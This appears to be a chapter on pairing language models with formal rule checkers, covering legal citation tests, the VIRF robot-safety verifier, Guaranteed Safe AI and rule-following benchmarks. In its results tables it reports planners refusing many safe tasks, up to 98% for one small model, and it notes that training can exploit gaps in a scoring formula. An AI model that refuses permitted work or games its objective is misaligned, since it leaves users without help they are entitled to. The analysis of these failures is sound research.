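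Wiles asked GPT-4 to translate four legal statements into code. Three of the translations ran and looked plausible but encoded the wrong rule, an error that a syntax check would miss. Two placed obligations on the wrong people, although in one of them the correct expectation appeared in the code comments. The third measured distance with the wrong geometry. Four statements are too few to estimate an error rate, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the test is weak evidence about current models.

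Dahl and Martínez (2026), in *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, tested newer models on formal rules, though not on statutes. The *Bluebook* is a manual of more than 500 pages on how to format American legal citations. Its rules are public and detailed, and most correct answers leave no room for judgement. The researchers gave six models accurate details of a source and asked for a complete citation:

| Method | Accuracy |
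|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.7% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) to 51.3% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Model with access to the rules | 63.1% |
| Model with a rule engine | Up to 85.5% |

The scoring was strict, since a citation with the wrong italics counted as wrong. The models ran without extended reasoning by default, but turning it on for GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. In a separate comparison at five law reviews, a reasoning model scored far below the average student competing to become an editor.

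In the most accurate method, a language model picks out the parts of the citation, such as the names of the parties, the court and the year, and a conventional program arranges them according to the rules. The work is divided as in the nationality program, except that a model supplies the facts instead of an official. The conventional program applies the same rule in the same way every time, but if the model gives it the wrong court, the citation will be correctly formatted and name the wrong court.

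## Written rules and formal checks for language models

In the most accurate method for legal citations, a language model supplied the facts and a conventional program applied the rules. Some researchers use a similar combination for robot safety, in which a language model proposes an action and a rule-based program checks it before the robot moves. Researchers call such hybrids neurosymbolic because they combine a neural network (the language model) with a symbolic system (the rule-based program). People can trace every refusal to a rule, but someone still has to write the rules, and a person or program still has to determine which symbols apply to each situation.

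### Heating soup in a metal pot

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes VIRF, a hybrid system for household robots. Suppose someone asks the robot to heat the soup in a metal pot. The language model plans seven steps, ending with putting the pot in the microwave, closing the door and turning the microwave on.

Kitchen safety advice warns against this. VIRF stores such warnings as formal definitions of unsafe states, together with background knowledge about objects. Rewritten in the style of the library rules, the relevant part is:

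```
unsafe(M)        if  microwave(M) and on(M)
                     and contains(M, X) and metal(X)
metal(X)         if  pot(X)
```

A vision model looks at pictures of the kitchen and turns them into facts, such as `pot(pot1)` and `microwave(m1)`. An inference engine, here called a solver, then goes through the plan. For each step it takes a copy of the facts, changes only those that the step affects, and looks for anything that fits a definition of an unsafe state:

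| Step | Change to the facts | Unsafe state? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Robot holds the pot, microwave is open | No |
| 5 | Microwave contains the pot | No |
| 6 | Microwave is closed | No |
| 7 | Microwave is on | Yes |

VIRF rejects the plan and converts the solver's proof into a short report in English that names the step, the rule and the facts that caused the problem. The language model uses the report to revise its plan. In the paper's example, the new plan is to pour the soup into a glass bowl, and the solver approves it. If the facts are contradictory or incomplete, VIRF can ask the user.

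The solver takes one or two seconds to check each step. VIRF checks the steps in parallel, so a whole plan takes about three seconds, which is fast enough for planning but too slow for catching a falling glass.

All three kinds of failure can enter this example:

| Failure | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The pot is made of glass, but the background rule classes every pot as metal | Refuses a safe plan |
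| Adaptability | The microwave is also a hot-air oven, and the user wants to bake on its metal tray | Refuses a safe plan |
| Anticipation | The user wants to cook a whole potato, and no symbol stands for steam trapped under the skin | Approves a plan that could make the potato burst |

The potato example comes from Wu and colleagues' own work. They tested VIRF on an existing set of tasks, noticed that the task set's makers had overlooked this danger, and relabelled the tasks that involved it as unsafe.

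### When a fact is missing

Wu and colleagues rejected the closed-world assumption, which treats any unrecorded fact as false, because a robot's sensors miss things. If the vision model fails to record that a container holds a flammable liquid, a Prolog program will treat the liquid as not flammable. VIRF uses OWL 2, a standard language for defining categories, which makes the open-world assumption that a missing fact is unknown rather than false.

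The open-world assumption gives less protection than it seems to, because VIRF's published checking procedure approves a plan unless the solver can prove that some state is unsafe. If the facts don't include the material of a bowl in the microwave, the solver can't prove that the microwave contains metal, so the plan passes. In effect, the procedure makes the closed-world assumption at the last step, because it treats a failure to prove danger as safety.

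As a remedy, Wu and colleagues let the vision model enter "unknown" as an object's material and add a rule against running a microwave with such an object inside. This works only for properties that have such a rule. They acknowledge that, without a suitable rule, VIRF would not flag putting a cat in a microwave as unsafe, and they rely on general rules, such as one about living things, to cover cases like this.

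### Translating safety advice into logic

The team collected about 40 safety documents from food agencies, fire services and similar sources. A search program found relevant passages, and Gemini 2.5, a Google model, drafted a formal rule from each and cited the sentences it had used. Three experts then checked the 124 drafts:

| Experts' decision | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 63 | 51% |
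| Accepted after a minor correction to syntax or names | 21 | 17% |
| Accepted after a correction to the meaning | 8 | 6% |
| Rejected | 32 | 26% |

Some drafts were too broad, such as a rule about liquids that should have covered only flammable ones. Others described hazards the source did not mention. The experts also rejected drafts for being redundant or irrelevant, so the model misread its sources less often than the table might suggest. Checking took about three and a half minutes per rule, and the team had 92 usable rules after two working days. This was far less expensive than encoding a chemistry textbook for Project Halo.

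The audit is more informative than some other recent figures. The 2025 test on French tax law checked only syntax. The 99% soundness reported for repeated translation does concern meaning, but soundness counts only wrong approvals as errors, so a checker that rarely approves anything can also be 99% sound.

But the people who judged the 92 rules belonged to the project, and some of the rules they accepted are questionable. One defines a toxic gas hazard as ammonia near bleach. The danger comes from mixing them, but two closed bottles on a shelf also satisfy the rule. In one demonstration, the team showed the system a dirty sink with both cleaners beside it and asked it to use "the cleaners available". Without VIRF, the language model planned to pour from both bottles, and VIRF was right to refuse. But the rule would also block a plan to use one cleaner while the other stood closed beside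 the sink.

### What 210 kitchen tasks showed

Wu and colleagues compared VIRF with other methods on 210 tasks in simulated kitchens. Some tasks were safe, and others were dangerous enough that the robot should refuse them. All the methods in this table used Gemini 2.5 as the planner:

| Method | Final plans with a hazard | Goals met | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
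| Model with a second model as critic | 7.6% | 57.3% | 18.9% |
| Model with the rules as plain text | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
| VIRF with only the rules from documents | 11.0% | 57.8% | 15.5% |
| VIRF with only the hand-written rules | 1.0% | 70.4% | 23.7% |
| VIRF without explanations | 0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| VIRF | 0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

When VIRF reported only that a plan was invalid, the model gave up on a third of the safe tasks. When the report also explained why, the model gave up on a fifth and needed only about one correction per task. A proof that shows which facts caused a refusal therefore helps the planner as well as the people who audit it.

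The 92 rules from documents made almost no difference by themselves, whereas 13 hand-written rules about everyday actions removed nearly all the hazards. Wu and colleagues explain that documents leave out such knowledge because it is often tacit. Lenat started Cyc to address the same gap. The choice of tasks also matters, because about 45% of the hazards came from simple actions such as throwing or dropping something. The simulator had no raw meat or children, so many of the rules from documents could not apply.

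VIRF produced no hazards in 210 plans, but even if the tasks were a random sample, that result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true hazard rate of up to 1.4%. The model given the rules as plain text produced only about two hazardous plans, so the test can't establish that VIRF is safer than that model.

When the planner was Qwen-72B, an older and less capable model than Gemini, 1.3% of VIRF's final plans were still hazardous. VIRF is supposed to release a plan only after the solver has approved it, so if the system ran as described, the solver had approved these plans. The absence of hazardous plans with Gemini therefore depended partly on which plans Gemini proposed. With the much smaller Qwen-7B, VIRF again had no hazardous plans, but it met none of the goals and refused 98% of the safe tasks.

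### Correct facts and brittle labels

For the main test, the team photographed each kitchen from several angles, merged the vision model's descriptions, and had an expert correct the result before VIRF used it. Like nuPlan, this test left out errors in perception, which are likely to be common in a real kitchen.

In 30 scenes without correction, the vision system scored 76.3% on a measure that counts both missed and invented objects. It took nearly three minutes per scene. The measure covered only object names, but the safety rules also depend on what the objects are made of and whether they are hot, open or switched on.

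Wu and colleagues tested some perception errors. They recorded a plate as both plastic and metallic, marked the contents of a spray bottle as unknown, and deleted the knife from a task that involved slicing a tomato. VIRF refused to go ahead or asked for help every time. But all these errors showed up in the facts as a contradiction, an "unknown" or a missing tool. If the vision model mistakes clear plastic for glass, the facts are wrong but still complete and consistent, so the solver will approve a plan that could melt the container.

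The paper gives this confusion between glass and plastic as an example of "the brittleness of symbol grounding". In another example, a vision model may describe a material with a word missing from VIRF's vocabulary, so the rule never matches. The Boston thyroid reminder failed the same way when the hospital changed the code for amiodarone.

### New facts but no new laws

VIRF can update its facts, for instance when a user tells it what a bottle contains, but it cannot add or change its safety rules, which Wu and colleagues call "laws". They suggest how a later version might learn these too. If a robot knocked over a tall, narrow glass, a language model would draft a general rule that top-heavy objects need slower movements. A solver would check that the draft did not contradict the existing rules, and an expert might approve it. The robot would then apply the rule to every top-heavy object.

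This would make the system more adaptable, but the solver's check is weak because a rule can agree with all the others and still be false, like the rule that every pot is metal. The robot would also learn only after an accident or a correction, so the method would not help it anticipate a new kind of harm.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the modelled world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a three-part approach to formally checking AI systems far more capable than a kitchen robot. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. VIRF can serve as a small illustration, with its background knowledge and descriptions of actions as the world model, its definitions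 of unsafe states as the specification, and its solver as the verifier.

The main argument for this approach is that testing only samples a system's behaviour. After 210 successful tasks, the next one may still fail. A proof covers every situation the world model can represent, including those nobody thought to test. This coverage matters most where a single failure could be irreversible. An auditor can also examine the world model and the proof without understanding the neural network that produced the plan.

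The main objection is that the proof covers only the modelled world. The world model takes the place of D in the Warsaw formula, and if the model is false, the proof guarantees nothing about the real world. For example, the proof about the rescue robot did not cover the dilemma in which the physical robot had failed.

A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to p if the world model is adequate, and the probability that the model is inadequate is q. In the worst case, an inadequate model always leads to harm, so the most that the proof can establish is

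P(harm) ≤ (1 − q)p + q

If p is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, the limit is just over one in a hundred. Lowering it substantially requires a better world model, because a stronger proof would hardly change it.

Supporters can reply that the world model can assign probabilities to many descriptions of the world, and that engineers can require the system to be safe under all the plausible ones. This should reduce q, but the model still cannot include a possibility that nobody has described, which was McCarthy's difficulty with the boat. Engineers can also monitor the system and stop it when events depart from the model, if they can detect the departure before the harm occurs.

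The strength of the objection depends on the subject. If the requirement is that one computer program must not overwrite another's memory, engineers can describe nearly everything relevant, and q may be very small. For a robot that shares a kitchen with a toddler, q will be much larger. Formal guarantees are therefore easier to obtain in artificial settings than in the open-ended ones where people most want them.

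### Are objectives just another kind of rule?

In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix argues that training a system only moves the problem of writing down how it should act. In his account, symbolic systems were too rigid because people had to write a rule for every contingency. Neural networks did better because they can learn rules of action that people find hard to express. But training still requires an objective function, a formula that scores how well the system is doing, and people write that formula by hand.

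A learned system's objective is a formula that only approximates what its designers want. An image classifier's objective, for example, may measure how closely its labels match the correct ones in a set of examples. Learning changes the system's behaviour but not the formula. LaCroix concludes that a learned system acts flexibly but still has brittle "values", by which he means its objectives. He argues that to make the objectives flexible too, people and machines must be able to communicate in language, because only language lets people explain what they want in as much detail as they need.

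The driving research provides evidence for the first part of this argument, since further training against nuPlan's score made a planner's ride less smooth. The scoring formula left out some of what passengers care about, and training did not make up for the omission.

But an objective is less rigid than a rule for action. The Intelligent Driver Model could not go round a parked van because it had no rule for doing so. An objective that rewards progress and penalizes collisions gives a high score to passing the van safely, even if its designers never thought about vans. Objectives therefore cope better with unforeseen situations, but they are just as open to the other two failures. A harm missing from the formula does not lower the score, and a measurement in the formula may not mean what its designers intended. Training can make these faults worse because it searches for whatever scores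 well, whereas MYCIN applied its rules without searching for gaps in them.

LaCroix considers the objection that a program could infer the objective from people's behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. He replies that many different objectives would explain the same behaviour, that the method wrongly assumes people act optimally, and that there may be no time to observe enough examples when the stakes are high. These are good reasons not to rely on behaviour alone, but they don't show that objectives have to be hand-written. Developers commonly train language models on people's comparisons between answers, so these judgements determine much of the objective.

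In the position paper *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue that a fixed objective that was right at first may fail as values change, for example when a society starts to care more about the environment. They present no measurements. They also give an example of why adapting is difficult. A manager asks an employee who values honesty to withhold some information from a client during a negotiation. A system that learned from this episode would have to recognize the compromise as temporary, or it might conclude that honesty no longer mattered.

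LaCroix's stronger claim, that language is necessary for aligning a system closely with human values, is harder to test. The kitchen experiment offers a partial comparison. Explaining refusals in English made VIRF more useful, but the solver could prevent hazards in these tasks without those explanations.

He also denied that language models offer a solution. In July 2022, he called them impressive "syntax engines" and argued that they seem to understand language because their readers supply the meaning. But his argument requires only that people can change what a system does by telling it what they want. In the kitchen tests, giving Gemini the safety rules as ordinary text prevented most of the hazardous plans, whether or not Gemini understood the rules.

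### Rules in plain language

If a model can follow rules in plain English, translating them into logic may be unnecessary. Early models were not good enough at this. *SoFA* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on 55 rules, each requiring a particular sentence in certain answers. One rule applied when a user asked for advice about diet or nutrition, but not when a user asked how plants feed themselves through photosynthesis. A model passed only if it included the sentence when the rule applied and left it out otherwise. About half the questions that triggered a rule also contained a request that conflicted with it.

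No model passed the tests for more than 40% of the rules. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at putting a rule ahead of a conflicting user request, but it scored lower overall because it had more trouble recognizing when a question fell outside a rule's scope.

Lu and colleagues then built a training set of more than 20,000 rules, with questions inside and outside their scope. They had GPT-3.5 write the training answers by first working out what the user wanted, whether the rule covered it, and which instruction should take priority. This makes the interpretation explicit, but it still relies on a language model.

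These models are now several generations old, and the kitchen results with Gemini suggest how much rule-following has improved. The gap between plain text and formal logic was also small for the weaker Qwen-72B, which produced hazardous plans in 1.7% of cases with the rules as text and 1.3% with VIRF. The comparison favoured VIRF, which had the expert's corrected description of each kitchen while the models with plain-text rules did not, so some of the gap may come from more accurate facts rather than from logic.

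Plain language helps most with cases that the rule writers didn't consider. A model that reads "no metal in the microwave" may know that a hot-air oven needs its metal tray, and that a whole potato can burst, although no rule mentions either. However, a model may not act on what it knows about a danger. Warnings about mixing ammonia and bleach are common, yet Gemini planned to use both. A model that can make sensible exceptions can also make bad ones, and it may decide differently the next time. An engineer can correct a formal rule once for every later case, as with Cyc.

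A model that reads the rule and the scene together can still misinterpret them, and the error may be harder to trace than in VIRF. In VIRF, someone can check which facts the solver used and find that it treated a glass pot as metal. A model that reads both together may never output how it classified the pot, and any explanation it generates afterwards may be unreliable.

Formal rules had a much larger advantage in the legal citation test, probably because a citation's court and year are usually easy to identify, but formatting them correctly takes many exact rules, which a program applies more reliably than a model does. In the kitchen task, the rules are simple, and recognizing what is in the room is harder. A solver would not help much with the photosynthesis question either, because something else would first have to determine whether the question was about diet.
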